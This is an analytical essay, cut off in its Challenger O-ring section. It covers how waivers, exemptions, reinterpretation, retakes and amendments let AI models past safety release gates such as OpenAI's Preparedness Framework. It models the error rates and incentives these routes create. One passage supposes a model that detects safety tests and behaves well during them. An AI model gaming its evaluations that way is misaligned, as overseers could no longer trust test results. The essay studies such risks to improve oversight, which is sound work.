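# Waivers and escape clauses in safety-gated AI release decisions

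## Safety gates and the ways past them

A safety gate is a decision point where a product, a person or an AI model must meet stated criteria before being released. Airliners go through one before they carry passengers, as do pupils in many places before they get a diploma. Most gates have ways past them, such as a waiver, a second kind of evidence or a change to the rule. These affect what gets released and how people behave beforehand if they expect to use one.

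OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, publishes its safety gate in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). This is a frontier safety framework, an AI developer's published policy that ties levels of model capability to required safeguards. It covers biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and the ability of AI to speed up AI research. In each area, OpenAI sets capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which it requires stronger safeguards. A model counts as "High" in biology, for instance, if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. At the higher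 "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must have the safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans a release.

### Who recommends, who decides, who oversees

Every covered model goes through automated tests before deployment. Staff write up the results in a Capabilities Report and send it to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of OpenAI leaders from several departments. SAG judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. The test scores alone don't settle this, because the framework also calls for a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence.

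A model over the threshold also has a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the harm could occur, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. SAG can then recommend deployment, ask for more evaluation of the safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose better ones or different conditions of release.

SAG's role is advisory, and the decision belongs to "OpenAI Leadership", which the framework defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. Leadership can reject SAG's recommendations or decide without SAG's participation (SAG cannot "filibuster", in the framework's wording). Leadership also appoints SAG's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can reverse a decision, but no provision requires a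 release to wait for its vote.

The framework has no provision called a waiver, but leadership's listed duties include "accepting any residual risks". Some risk remains even with good safeguards, so the phrase may only mean that leadership makes the final decision on whether the safeguards are good enough. Or it may mean that the chief executive can accept a risk that SAG has found too large, which would make the chief executive a grantor, the person with the power to grant a waiver. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, supports the first, stricter reading. Under it, a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels stays undeployed until further measures bring the risk down. However, OpenAI itself determines what is acceptable, and the newer document refers to the older one for details of who approves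 a deployment.

An outsider would have trouble telling the two apart. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, redacted where it thinks necessary. Employees may ask for a summary of SAG's recommendation, but the company does not promise to publish the recommendation itself.

The 2025 text is version 2. AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)* dates the first version to December 2023. OpenAI (2026) called the Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks when it published the governance framework in May 2026, so the newer document did not replace it. That August, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or crossing the framework's thresholds, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Web and news searches turned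 up no finished successor, but OpenAI's practice has changed in the meantime. Its November post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes a safety review before a model can advance from research to internal use and from there to the public. It also says that the company held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The post's wording on oversight is looser than version 2's. It says determinations "may be reviewed" with SAG, whereas version 2 has SAG review every covered deployment, although the post also covers stages well before deployment.

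### One failed test

Suppose a developer requires any model with High cyber capability to refuse at least 99% of attack requests in a fixed test before public release, and its newest model refuses 96%. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI's framework contains no such figure.) The developer still has several ways to release the model.

A **waiver** is case-by-case permission to proceed even though the model has not met a criterion. For example, the chief executive sees the 96 and approves the release anyway. Whoever grants the waiver may make it conditional on an extra safeguard, called a compensating measure, such as a human check on every account that the monitoring software flags. An **exemption** relieves a named product, applicant or class of the criterion, usually for a fixed time or number. If the rule exempts any model with fewer than a thousand users for its first six months, the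 96 has no consequences until the six months end or the model reaches a thousand users.

An **alternative pathway** lets the developer satisfy the gate with evidence other than the standard test. For example, it could show that its monitors catch attackers and shut them out within minutes, without raising the model's refusal score. Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has a similar structure. For each plausible route to harm, the company can argue that users cannot extract the dangerous help, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. One of these claims may be enough.

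**Reclassification** moves the model into a category to which the gate does not apply. Staff might re-examine the capability results and conclude that the model falls just short of the High capability threshold, so the refusal test no longer applies. They might also decide that the model is a minor update of an older one and needs no review of its own. If it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a model, the company's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes the final decision.

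**Reinterpretation** changes what people take the words to mean without changing the category or the wording. If "refuse" comes to include cases where the model answered and a filter then blocked the answer, a refusal score of 96 can become 99. Vague criteria make this easy. The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that version 2's sections on safeguards generally don't specify what level of assurance the safeguards must reach, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

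**Amendment** changes the wording so that the threshold becomes 95 for this model and all later ones. SAG recommends changes to the Preparedness Framework and leadership decides on them, as with releases. For the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to publish material changes and its reasons for them within 30 days of the update. A model could therefore, in principle, be released under a new rule before the public has seen the rule.

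In an **open breach**, the developer releases the model at 96 while the rule still requires 99, and nobody with the authority to permit the release has done so. An escape clause is any provision, written into the rule beforehand, that allows release without meeting the ordinary criteria. Exemptions and alternative pathways are normally escape clauses, and so is a power to waive if the rule confers one. Another is a competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards because a rival has released a comparable model with weaker ones. A breach relies on no such provision. From the outside it can look exactly like a waiver, since in both cases the model has been released without meeting the criterion. If the person who wants the release also holds the power to waive, the only difference is whether that person signed a waiver.

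| Way past the gate | What the record shows | Does the wording change? | Who else benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiver | Failed the test, released by permission | No | Nobody |
| Exemption | Test did not apply for now | No | The rest of the named class, if there is one |
| Alternative pathway | Met the other standard | No | Any model with the same kind of evidence |
| Reclassification | Outside the gate | No | Similar models, if staff treat them alike |
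| Reinterpretation | Passed | No | Later models, while the new reading lasts |
| Amendment | Passed | Yes | Every later model |
| Open breach | Failed the test, released anyway | No | Nobody |

A developer that counts only its waivers will undercount the models it released that did not meet the original criterion, because models released by reinterpreting or amending the criterion are recorded as having passed.

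### Is an exception only a narrower rule?

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer discussed rules and exceptions in "Exceptions", in the University of Chicago Law Review (1991). Finkelstein (2000), in *When the Rule Swallows the Exception*, quotes him as concluding that exceptions are continuous with the rules they belong to, and that someone who adds an exception is simply changing the rule. For example, one drafter of the refusal test might write that High models must refuse 99 of 100 attack requests, except models sold only to vetted security firms. Another might write that High models on sale to anyone other than vetted security firms must refuse 99 of 100. Both versions allow the same models to be released, although only the first contains an exception. On this view, a waiver for the model that scored 96 amends the rule for that one model.

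In *Playing by the Rules*, Schauer argued that a rule can contain any number of exceptions and still be a rule, but not if the decision-maker can add exceptions while applying it, in light of everything that seems relevant. Such a rule would bind only where the decision-maker would have reached the same result by applying the rule's purpose directly, so it would make no difference to the decision. He would let officials depart from the letter of a rule only when following it gives an absurd result, not whenever it fails to serve the rule's purpose in a particular case.

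Finkelstein thinks this distinction fails. If people already accept a qualification as part of the rule, it is not an exception, and if the qualification is new, then on Schauer's own account it changes the rule. Either way, the word "exception" refers to nothing. She holds that a true exception lies outside the rule and leaves it intact. If a sign reads "Do not enter unless authorized personnel", the "unless" clause is part of the rule. A doctor who runs in because someone behind the door is having a heart attack relies on an exception, and the rule still applies to everyone afterward as it did before.

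People who grant waivers tend to believe that the rule still stands and the case at hand is special. Finkelstein may well be right about the logic, but her objection doesn't address when somebody decides, which is the part of Schauer's distinction that matters most for a gate. If the criteria include an exception for vetted security firms, anyone with the customer list can check whether a model falls under it, and the developer can plan around it before the model exists. With a power to waive, people can check in advance only who will sign. A developer could also write that power into a narrower rule ("must refuse 99 of 100 unless the chief executive decides otherwise"), but people could predict how the rule would apply only as well as they could predict the chief executive's decision.

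H. L. A. Hart, the British legal philosopher, held that legal rules are necessarily open to defeat in particular cases, even when no exception is written down. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, replied that this is a contingent feature of some rules in some legal systems, not an essential feature of rules. If he is right, a safety gate can be a rule without any waiver, and those who include one have made a choice that they can be asked to defend.

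### Why gates have waivers at all

A gate can release an unsafe candidate, which is a false pass, or hold back a safe one, which is a false block. The model that refused 96 requests may be harmless if the four it answered were textbook exercises, in which case holding it back is a false block. Another model may refuse 99 but give real help with the hundredth, or with a kind of attack the test didn't include, and releasing it would be a false pass. People usually argue for waivers by pointing to false blocks.

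One reason to expect waivers is that release criteria are crude. *The Gap* (Alexander, 1991) describes an "always-possible gap" between what people have most reason to do, all things considered, and what they have reason to make their rules require. The gap remains even after counting the value of having rules and the damage done by departing from them. So a developer could be right to adopt the 99-in-100 rule and also right to think that releasing a model that fails it today would do more good than harm. Crude criteria can also let a dangerous model pass, and a waiver doesn't help with a danger that the test missed. OpenAI treats any single round of capability testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities.

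Drafters also write rules for the cases they can foresee. In April 2025 OpenAI had worked out safeguards for High models but had no standard yet for Critical ones. Version 2 of its framework requires only that further development of Critical models halt until such a standard exists, and the company expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Sixteen months later, OpenAI said it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for a forthcoming model, Astra. It called the finding preliminary and paused the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Someone has to exercise judgement when no rule yet covers a case, and a waiver procedure is one way to determine who.

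Emergencies are the most familiar reason to allow a way past a gate. Lawyers like to argue over a rule that forbids vehicles in the park, and almost nobody thinks it keeps out an ambulance on call. According to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, that exception comes from the social practice of giving and receiving instructions rather than from the rule's words, since the same emergency would excuse someone from an instruction worded entirely differently. A comparable case for AI might be an attack on a hospital network when the best tool for finding the vulnerability is a model that has not yet cleared the gate. If the rule has no emergency clause, people under that pressure may breach it, or stretch its words until they seem to allow the release. A written power to waive would at least record who made the decision. The emergency provision in OpenAI's framework shortens the review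 but does not let anyone skip it. When a risk of severe harm develops quickly, the company can ask its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to fast-track the report.

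## How a second route changes the errors a gate makes

Any route that releases safe candidates a gate has wrongly stopped will also release some unsafe ones. Fairly simple arithmetic gives the number of each. Much of it comes from research on exams, since most exams have several parts and many students get more than one try.

### Three rules for combining tests

Under a *conjunctive* rule, a candidate must pass every test. Under a *disjunctive* rule, passing any one is enough. A *compensatory* rule adds or averages the scores, so a strong result can offset a weak one. *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components* (Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger, 2015) treats a retake as a disjunctive rule, because a student who may sit an exam twice needs to pass only once. Many systems mix the rules. First-year psychology students in Rotterdam, for example, needed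 an average of 6.0 out of 10 and no grade below 4.0.

Suppose an AI release gate has one test for help with biological weapons and another for help with cyberattacks. A compensatory rule would let an excellent cyber score make up for a poor biology score, which is hard to defend because a model's refusal to write malware does nothing to stop someone who wants a pathogen. Safety gates therefore tend to be conjunctive, meaning that a model must pass every test.

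Under a conjunctive rule, which requires a candidate to pass every test, each additional test is another chance for a good candidate to fail because of measurement error. The psychometrician Frederic Lord showed in 1962 that a conjunctive rule is not the best one to apply to error-prone scores, even if the true standard is conjunctive. In *Estimating Classification Accuracy for Complex Decision Rules Based on Multiple Scores*, Douglas and Mislevy (2010) used data from the GED, an American exam, to show that the way scores are combined can greatly affect accuracy.

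Yocarini's *Testing in Higher Education* (2019) measured the trade-off by simulating students whose true ability was known. The conjunctive rule, which required a grade of 5.5 in every course, failed 31% of qualified students and passed 21% of unqualified ones, averaged over many conditions. The compensatory rule, which required only an average of 5.5, failed 2% of the qualified and passed 62% of the unqualified. These percentages don't refer to the same students, because each rule also defined who counted as qualified. The compensatory rule made fewer mistakes overall when the required grade was 5.5, but the conjunctive rule made fewer when it was 6.5. Yocarini also found that the choice of tests matters as much as the rule for combining them, as Chester had concluded in 2003.

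### A waiver adds an "or"

With a waiver route, a candidate is released if it passes every test *or* if the grantor approves it. This makes the overall rule partly disjunctive, even if every test is still compulsory on paper.

Let $b$ be the share of unsafe candidates that pass the gate. The gate stops the other $1-b$, and if the waiver route releases a share $w$ of those, the false-pass rate becomes

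$$b + (1-b)w.$$

This can't be smaller than $b$, because the grantor never sees the unsafe candidates that passed.

If the gate stops a share $a$ of safe candidates, and a share $v$ of those get a waiver, the false-block rate falls from $a$ to $a(1-v)$. A grantor who approves 80% of the safe applicants removes 80% of the false blocks.

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares organisations where a project that one manager rejects can go to another with organisations where two managers must both approve. If each manager independently approves a bad project with probability $p$, it goes ahead with probability $p(2-p)$ under the second-chance rule and $p^2$ under double approval. When $p$ is 10%, these are 19% and 1%, but double approval also rejects more good projects.

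### A thousand candidates

Take 1,000 candidates, of which 100 are unsafe. The gate stops 90 of the unsafe ones and 45 of the 900 safe ones. All 135 apply for a waiver, and the grantor approves 80% of the safe applicants and 20% of the unsafe ones. (Assume for now that the prospect of a waiver doesn't change who comes to the gate, or in what condition.)

| | Unsafe | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100 | 900 |
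| Pass the gate | 10 | 855 |
| Apply for a waiver | 90 | 45 |
| Get a waiver | 18 | 36 |
| Released in total | 28 | 891 |
| Still held back | 72 | 9 |

False passes rise from 10 to 28, which matches the formula (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28), and false blocks fall from 45 to 9.

Only a tenth of the candidates are unsafe, but two thirds of the waiver applicants are, because the gate is 18 times as likely to stop an unsafe candidate as a safe one. A more accurate gate would raise the unsafe share of the applicants the grantor sees. If it stopped only 9 safe candidates instead of 45, ten out of every eleven applicants would be unsafe.

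The grantor in this example is four times as likely to approve a safe applicant as an unsafe one. Even so, a third of the waivers go to unsafe candidates, whereas only about 1% of the candidates that pass the gate are unsafe.

Whether this is a good trade depends on the stakes. The waivers add 36 safe releases and 18 unsafe ones, so they pay only if one unsafe release costs less than twice what one safe release is worth. More generally, if an unsafe release does $H$ times as much harm as a safe release does good, waivers pay when

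$$\frac{v}{w} > H \times \frac{\text{unsafe applicants}}{\text{safe applicants}}.$$

Suppose approving an unsafe applicant does 100 times as much harm as approving a safe one does good. If there are two unsafe applicants for every safe one, the grantor must approve safe applicants at more than 200 times the rate of unsafe ones for waivers to do more good than harm. A grantor who approves 80% of safe applicants can therefore approve at most 0.4% of unsafe ones. With only 90 unsafe applicants, that usually means approving none. The grantor in the table approves one in five unsafe applicants, which is fifty times that limit.

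A grantor could also approve far fewer applicants of both kinds. Approving one in ten safe applicants would be enough, provided that fewer than one in 2,000 unsafe applicants were approved. So a grantor who recognises only the most obvious false blocks can still do some good, but has to turn down nearly everyone else.

At these stakes, releasing nothing would be better than using the gate, even without waivers. The gate's 10 false passes do as much harm as 1,000 safe releases do good, and it allows only 855 safe releases. Anyone who thinks the harm is that large should probably tighten the test before debating waivers.

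### Repeated attempts

A retake is a second route to release that doesn't require anyone to grant a waiver. If an unsafe candidate has a 10% chance of passing each time and the attempts are independent, its chance of passing at least once is 27.1% in three attempts (1 − 0.9³), 41% in five and 65% in ten. A developer could get the same effect without asking for a retake by testing ten nearly identical versions of a model and releasing whichever one passes.

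Retakes let almost every safe candidate pass eventually. If each has a 5% chance of failing any one try, only one in 8,000 fails three in a row. In the example of 1,000 candidates, allowing three tries would release about 17 more unsafe candidates and nearly all of the 45 safe ones that failed the first time. That is slightly better than the grantor's result, but it is still worthwhile only if the harm from releasing an unsafe candidate is less than about 2.6 times the benefit of releasing a safe one.

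Möltner and colleagues worked this out for a set of medical exams at Heidelberg. Students had to pass two written papers and a practical exam, and could retake each one twice. In the researchers' model, which they fitted to the results of 147 students, 17% of unqualified students passed all three parts at the first attempt, and 3.5% of qualified students failed at least one. With the retakes, 53% of the unqualified eventually passed and only 0.23% of the qualified failed. It helps the unqualified that they can pass the parts on different days. A student who gets lucky on one paper keeps that pass while trying again at another. (Real pass rates by alternative routes, in schools, come later.)

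The model assumes that students know no more at the retake than they did the first time. This has some support from research cited by the Touchstone Institute, a Canadian organisation concerned with competency exams, in which retakes brought no significant improvement for borderline examinees. With AI models, whether the assumption holds depends on what the developer does between attempts. A developer that fixes the fault submits a safer model, so a later pass needn't be an error, but one that only runs the same test again gets another chance at a lucky result.

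### When the same errors recur

The 27.1% figure assumes that errors are independent across tries. Suppose an unsafe model passes because the test has no questions about the one kind of attack it helps with. It will pass every time, while an unsafe model that helps with attacks the test does cover will fail every time. If errors repeat perfectly like this, an unsafe model has the same 10% chance of passing in three tries as in one.

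*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) models the cases in between. Each judgement in the model depends partly on chance and partly on a factor that all the judges share, and the correlation measures how much they share. Putting a 10% false-pass rate and a correlation of 0.6 into the model gives a false-pass rate of about 20% over three tries. Retakes also help safe candidates less, since about 0.8% of them would fail all three times, compared with 0.0125% if the attempts were independent.

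Correlations of 0.6 seem realistic for AI judges. Li and Hai collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models, which approved or rejected items with known answers, such as factual claims and computer programs. Among openly available models from different families, the average correlation was about 0.58 on good items and 0.60 on bad ones. When they asked the same model repeatedly, the median correlation was 1.00. None of the items were safety tests of AI models, so the numbers may not carry over exactly. But if a developer uses a language model to grade its safety test, asking the same model again will probably change very little.

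A human grantor can have the same problem. If the test wrongly marks textbook answers as dangerous and the grantor reads only the test report, the grantor will tend to reject the same safe models. The formula $b + (1-b)w$ still holds, since $w$ covers only candidates that the gate stopped. But when the grantor shares the test's errors, estimates of $w$ and $v$ based on the grantor's record with candidates in general are likely to be too high, and the waiver route will do less harm and less good than expected.

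Shared errors do more damage where a rule requires several approvals. If two reviewers each approve 10% of unsafe candidates, both would approve 1% if their errors were independent, but about 4% if their errors had a correlation of 0.6. Adding a second signature to a waiver therefore gives less protection than it seems, especially if both people have read the same report.

It's still more important to get right how bad each error is than to get the correlations right. When Li and Hai based the number of required approvals on how bad each of the two errors was, instead of using a simple majority, the average loss fell from 60.25 to 52.50 on their scale. Also accounting for correlation lowered it to 50.77.

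### When the waiver review has better evidence

So far the grantor has had no better evidence than the test. A waiver review can improve the gate if it uses evidence that separates safe candidates from unsafe ones much better than the test does.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a way to measure this for red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. A failed attack is evidence of safety only to the extent that the same attack would succeed more often against an unsafe model than a safe one. If an attack works on 90% of both safe and unsafe models, its result doesn't help distinguish them.

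In one of Kaur's illustrations, a campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. Suppose the grantor approves only applicants that withstand three such campaigns. If the campaigns are independent, 72.9% of safe applicants will get a waiver and 0.1% of unsafe ones, a ratio of 729. That is well above the 200 needed when the harm is 100 times the benefit. Of the 135 applicants in the example, about 33 safe ones would be released, and the chance of releasing any unsafe ones would be less than one in ten. However, Kaur's rates are hypothetical, and independence is a strong assumption. A model that detects tests and behaves well during them might withstand all three campaigns for the same reason.

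Asking more ordinary questions is a poor substitute when the harm is rare. Suppose an unsafe model gives a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts and an acceptable model does so once in 2,000. By Kaur's formula, the reviewer would need about 10,600 prompts in a row without a harmful answer to reach a ratio of 200. An acceptable model would give about five harmful answers over that many prompts, so almost no model would qualify.

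Even an excellent review leaves the gate's original 10 false passes in place. To reduce them, the developer has to make the test stricter and use the review to reverse the extra false blocks. Möltner and colleagues suggest a similar approach for exams, with a high pass mark on the first test and a second test designed to distinguish among those who fail it. Suppose the stricter gate stops 99 of the 100 unsafe candidates but also 180 of the 900 safe ones, and the review then approves 95% of the safe applicants and 2% of the unsafe ones. The result is about 3 false passes and 9 false blocks, compared with 10 and 45 for the original gate alone. The "waiver" here is the second stage of a test, and most of the safe candidates that go through it are ordinary cases.

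*Deployment-complete benchmarking* (2026) shows how much a second route can reduce errors, although its data are on materials rather than AI safety. Deciding every candidate on the benchmark evidence gave the wrong answer for 20.3% of them. Deciding only the clear cases that way and sending the rest for further measurement cut the error rate to 0.128%. But only 2.46% of cases were clear, so the other 97.54% needed measurement. In one comparison, the two-stage approach was still cheaper overall if a measurement cost less than about a fifth as much as a wrong decision. In data on chemical toxicity, where the benchmark was wrong only 1.19% of the time, a measurement had to cost less than 1.18% as much as a wrong decision.

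For AI models, a simulated release may provide better evidence. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes running a new model on the openings of earlier conversations to estimate how often it will misbehave in real use. Where the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted it better than a set of challenging prompts did in all four categories compared, and better than the previous model's rate did in 8 of 11. For smaller changes, the simulation was more accurate than the prompts in only 2 of 5 categories and more accurate than the previous model's rate in only 3 of 9. The researchers caution that the errors limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form. A model that narrowly misses a criterion is a natural candidate for a waiver, but the difference in such a case may be too small for a simulation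 to settle.

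## What the chance of a waiver does to those who apply and those who grant

In the example of 1,000 candidates, the prospect of a waiver affected neither who came to the gate nor how well they had prepared. In practice it can affect both. A developer that expects a waiver has less reason to do the work the gate requires. A grantor who wants the release to go ahead, or who has approved similar ones before, will find it harder to refuse.

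### When skipping the work pays

Suppose that meeting the gate's criteria costs a developer $c$. The developer could instead skip the work and apply for a waiver, which costs $k$ and succeeds with probability $q$. If the grantor refuses, the developer has to do the work after all and also loses $D$ from the delay. On average, then, skipping the work costs

$$k + (1-q)(c+D),$$

which is less than $c$ when

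$$q > \frac{k+D}{c+D}.$$

With $c = 10$, $D = 5$ and $k = 1$, the break-even chance is 6/15, or 40%, so a developer comes out ahead by skipping the work even if the grantor refuses 55% of applicants. A waiver can therefore change what developers do even when they will probably be refused. If applying costs 4 instead of 1, the break-even chance rises to 9/15, or 60%.

Developers who find the work most expensive will try first. With $k = 1$ and $D = 5$, a developer facing a cost of 20 will skip the work once the chance of a waiver passes 24%, whereas one facing a cost of 5 needs 60%. A few sympathetic decisions can therefore draw in many more applicants, even if nobody announces a change of policy. Suppose developers judge their chances from the record, which stands at 3 grants in 10 applications. At 30%, only developers with costs above 15 apply. The next five applicants all have costs of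 20, and the grantor finds their hardship convincing and approves them. The record is now 8 in 15, or 53%, so developers with costs of 10 start skipping the work too. If five of those apply and get waivers, the record reaches 13 in 20, or 65%, which is high enough for developers with costs of 5 to do the same.

The grantor can stop this feedback by becoming stricter as the cases become weaker. That takes some resolve, since each applicant can point to the last one who succeeded. The feedback also depends on developers knowing about past waivers. Secret waivers wouldn't encourage other companies, but staff at the company that received them would still learn from them.

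It also matters whether the grantor can recognise a safe model. The grantor in the earlier example approved 80% of safe applicants and 20% of unsafe ones. At those odds, a developer that knows its model is safe would skip the work, and one that knows its model is unsafe would do it. That is a fairly good outcome, because the work is skipped where it is least necessary. Most developers won't be certain, though. A developer that thinks its model is safe with probability $p$ expects a waiver with probability $0.2 + 0.6p$, which exceeds 40% whenever $p$ is more than a third. An optimistic developer will easily be that confident. Raising the cost of applying from 1 to 4 raises the necessary confidence to two thirds.

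If the skipped work would have made the model safer, more unsafe candidates also reach the gate. In the earlier example, the gate and the grantor together released 28 of the 100 unsafe candidates. If the prospect of a waiver led another 50 developers to submit unsafe models, 42 of the 150 would be released at the same rate, even though the test had not changed and the grantor was just as careful.

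### Why a sensible grantor gives in

The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied state-owned firms in socialist economies. When these firms lost money, the government usually rescued them, so they had little reason to control their costs. Kornai called this a *soft budget constraint*. The firm has a budget on paper but can exceed it without going out of business.

Mathias Dewatripont and Eric Maskin showed in "Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies" (1995) that even a lender interested only in profit can end up in the government's position. In a simplified version of their model, a lender puts 10 into a project without knowing whether it will finish on time. A slow project needs another 10 and then pays back 15. Nobody would knowingly lend 20 to get back 15. But once the first 10 is spent, stopping loses all of it while continuing loses only 5 overall, so the lender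 continues. Entrepreneurs with slow projects foresee this and apply for loans they would not have sought from a lender who was sure to cut them off.

A grantor faces the same problem when a developer applies without having done the work. Suppose the costs are as above ($c = 10$, $D = 5$, $k = 1$) and releasing the model without the work would cause an expected harm of 12 to other people. Doing the work on time costs 10, so it is worth doing, but doing it late costs 15 because of the delay. A grantor who weighs everyone's costs fairly now compares a harm of 12 with a cost of 15 and approves the waiver. The developer expects this, so it applies at a cost of 1 instead of doing the work at a cost of 10. The total cost is 13 instead of 10, even though the grantor decided this case correctly.

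In this model, the grantor gives a waiver whenever the harm lies between $c$ and $c + D$. If the delay loss rises from 5 to 20, the break-even chance of a waiver rises from 40% to 70%, so fewer developers should gamble on getting one. But the range of harms that a fair-minded grantor will accept also grows, from 10–15 to 10–30. If developers know that the grantor takes the loss from delay into account, the threat of a long delay may not deter them at all.

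Dewatripont and Maskin's remedy was to make the rescue less attractive to the person deciding on it. When lenders are small, an unfinished project needs a second lender. The first lender then keeps only part of the proceeds, so it has less reason to supervise the project well. Continuing becomes less profitable, which makes the threat to stop believable. But small lenders can also turn away good projects that take a long time. Likewise, an outside grantor who loses nothing from a delayed release would find it easier to refuse both developers that gambled and developers whose releases the gate wrongly blocked.

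The comparison with lending probably understates the problem when someone inside the company grants the waiver. A lender who rescues a bad project bears the loss. If a developer's managers bear only a quarter of the harm from an unsafe release, they weigh a harm of 3, rather than the full 12, against 15.

### How a costly exit can preserve a commitment

The best rule may still include an escape clause. Economists have studied the same problem in monetary policy, where a government wants people to expect low inflation. Once workers and firms have agreed on wages, a little extra inflation makes labour cheaper and raises employment, so the government is tempted to allow it. Workers foresee this and ask for higher wages, so inflation rises but employment doesn't. A strict rule would keep expected inflation low if people believed it, but following it in a severe recession would do so much damage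 that few would expect the government to do so.

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) combines a strict policy with an escape clause. The government appoints a central banker who cares more about inflation than it does, but can dismiss the banker at some loss to itself. In ordinary times that loss would exceed the gain from a dismissal, so the banker keeps inflation low and people can rely on that. After an extreme shock, the gain would be larger than the loss. The banker knows this and moves policy toward what the government wants, just enough to avoid dismissal. In the model, the government never dismisses anyone, but the possibility of dismissal changes policy when keeping it strict would do the most damage.

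A safety gate could work in a similar way. Suppose a developer that openly breaks its own rule loses trust worth 10 points, because nobody believes its next promise. Releasing a model early is worth 3 points to it in an ordinary month and 20 in a rare emergency. The outcome depends on how much the developer loses by using the escape clause.

| Cost of using the clause | Ordinary month | Emergency |
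|---|---|---|
| No clause exists | Keeps the rule | Breaks the rule |
| 1 | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| 5 | Keeps the rule | Uses the clause |
| 12 | Keeps the rule | Breaks the rule |

Without an escape clause, the rule lasts until the first emergency and then collapses, because 20 is more than 10. If using the clause means a loss of 1, the developer uses it every month and might as well have no rule. A loss of 5 is too large to accept in ordinary months but smaller than the loss from a breach, so in an emergency the developer uses the clause, releases the model and still has a rule the month after. At 12, a breach means a smaller loss than using the clause. In this example, the loss from using the clause has to be more than 3 and less than 10.

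In "The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions" (2001), Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argue that an escape clause makes trade agreements easier to reach and helps them last, provided that using it carries a penalty, such as compensating the other country. A government that signs an agreement doesn't know which of its industries will later demand protection, or how strongly. If the agreement has no exit, an unexpectedly strong demand may push the government to abandon it. If governments can depart from the terms without penalty, they will do so constantly.

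How hard it is to get out of a rule also affects how strict a rule people are willing to adopt. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, argue that a key reason policymakers avoid strong commitments is the harm they would suffer from breaking them. By the same reasoning, an AI developer that can never waive its criteria might write weaker ones. Comparing a rule with waivers to the same rule without them would miss this effect.

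The argument depends on several assumptions that may not hold for safety gates. In Lohmann's model, the government most wants to override the banker when the public would also benefit most. A developer most wants to release a model early when it would gain the most from doing so, but a more valuable model isn't necessarily safer. If the price of a waiver is 5, developers that would gain 3 won't apply and those that would gain 20 will, whatever the risk to everyone else.

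Checking the facts of each case would address this directly. In "Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification" (2020), Marina Halac and Pierre Yared consider an agent who knows more than the person setting the rules but always wants to go further than that person would like. If checking the agent's claims is cheap enough, the best rule lets the agent act freely up to a limit and go beyond it only after a check, which determines how far. If checks cost more, the best rule may be different. For an AI gate, this suggests spending money on establishing whether the emergency is real and whether the model is safe enough for it, instead of only charging the applicant. This is feasible only if someone has a way to determine both.

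The person who decides must also face a penalty for granting a waiver, and often that happens only if others notice. In a later article, Lohmann rejects both the view that overriding an institution carries no political penalty and the view that the penalty is infinite. Some departures destroy an institution's credibility, while others go unnoticed or matter too little for anyone to object. The penalty depends on how people expect an audience to react. A waiver that only its grantor knows about carries no such penalty, so it belongs in the table row where the developer uses the clause every month.

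Expectations can also make an escape clause fail even when the penalty for using it is reasonable. If people expect a country to devalue its currency, they demand higher wages, its exports become too expensive, and holding the exchange rate means more unemployment. The government may then devalue only because everyone thought it would. Likewise, if a developer's customers and investors plan around a release date because they assume it will get any waiver it needs, refusing the waiver will do more harm than it would have otherwise. The same clause could therefore lead to either rare waivers or constant ones, depending on what people expected at the start.

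### The seals on the Space Shuttle

Many people who grant waivers are also responsible for keeping to a schedule, and the person who sets a condition may also waive it. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (often called the Rogers Commission) documented such a case in 1986.

The contractor Morton Thiokol built the Shuttle's two solid rocket boosters in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside, with the second ring as a backup. NASA required most systems to be able to suffer a failure and still end the mission safely. But a 1977 test showed that the joint opened under pressure instead of closing, which could leave the second ring unable to seal. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable". Thiokol disagreed that the problem was serious.

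By 1982 further tests had convinced Marshall's managers that the backup no longer worked once the motor reached 40% of its maximum pressure. That December they moved the joint from "Criticality 1R" (R for redundant) to "Criticality 1", which meant a single failure could destroy the Shuttle and kill the crew. The joint therefore no longer met the requirement for a backup.

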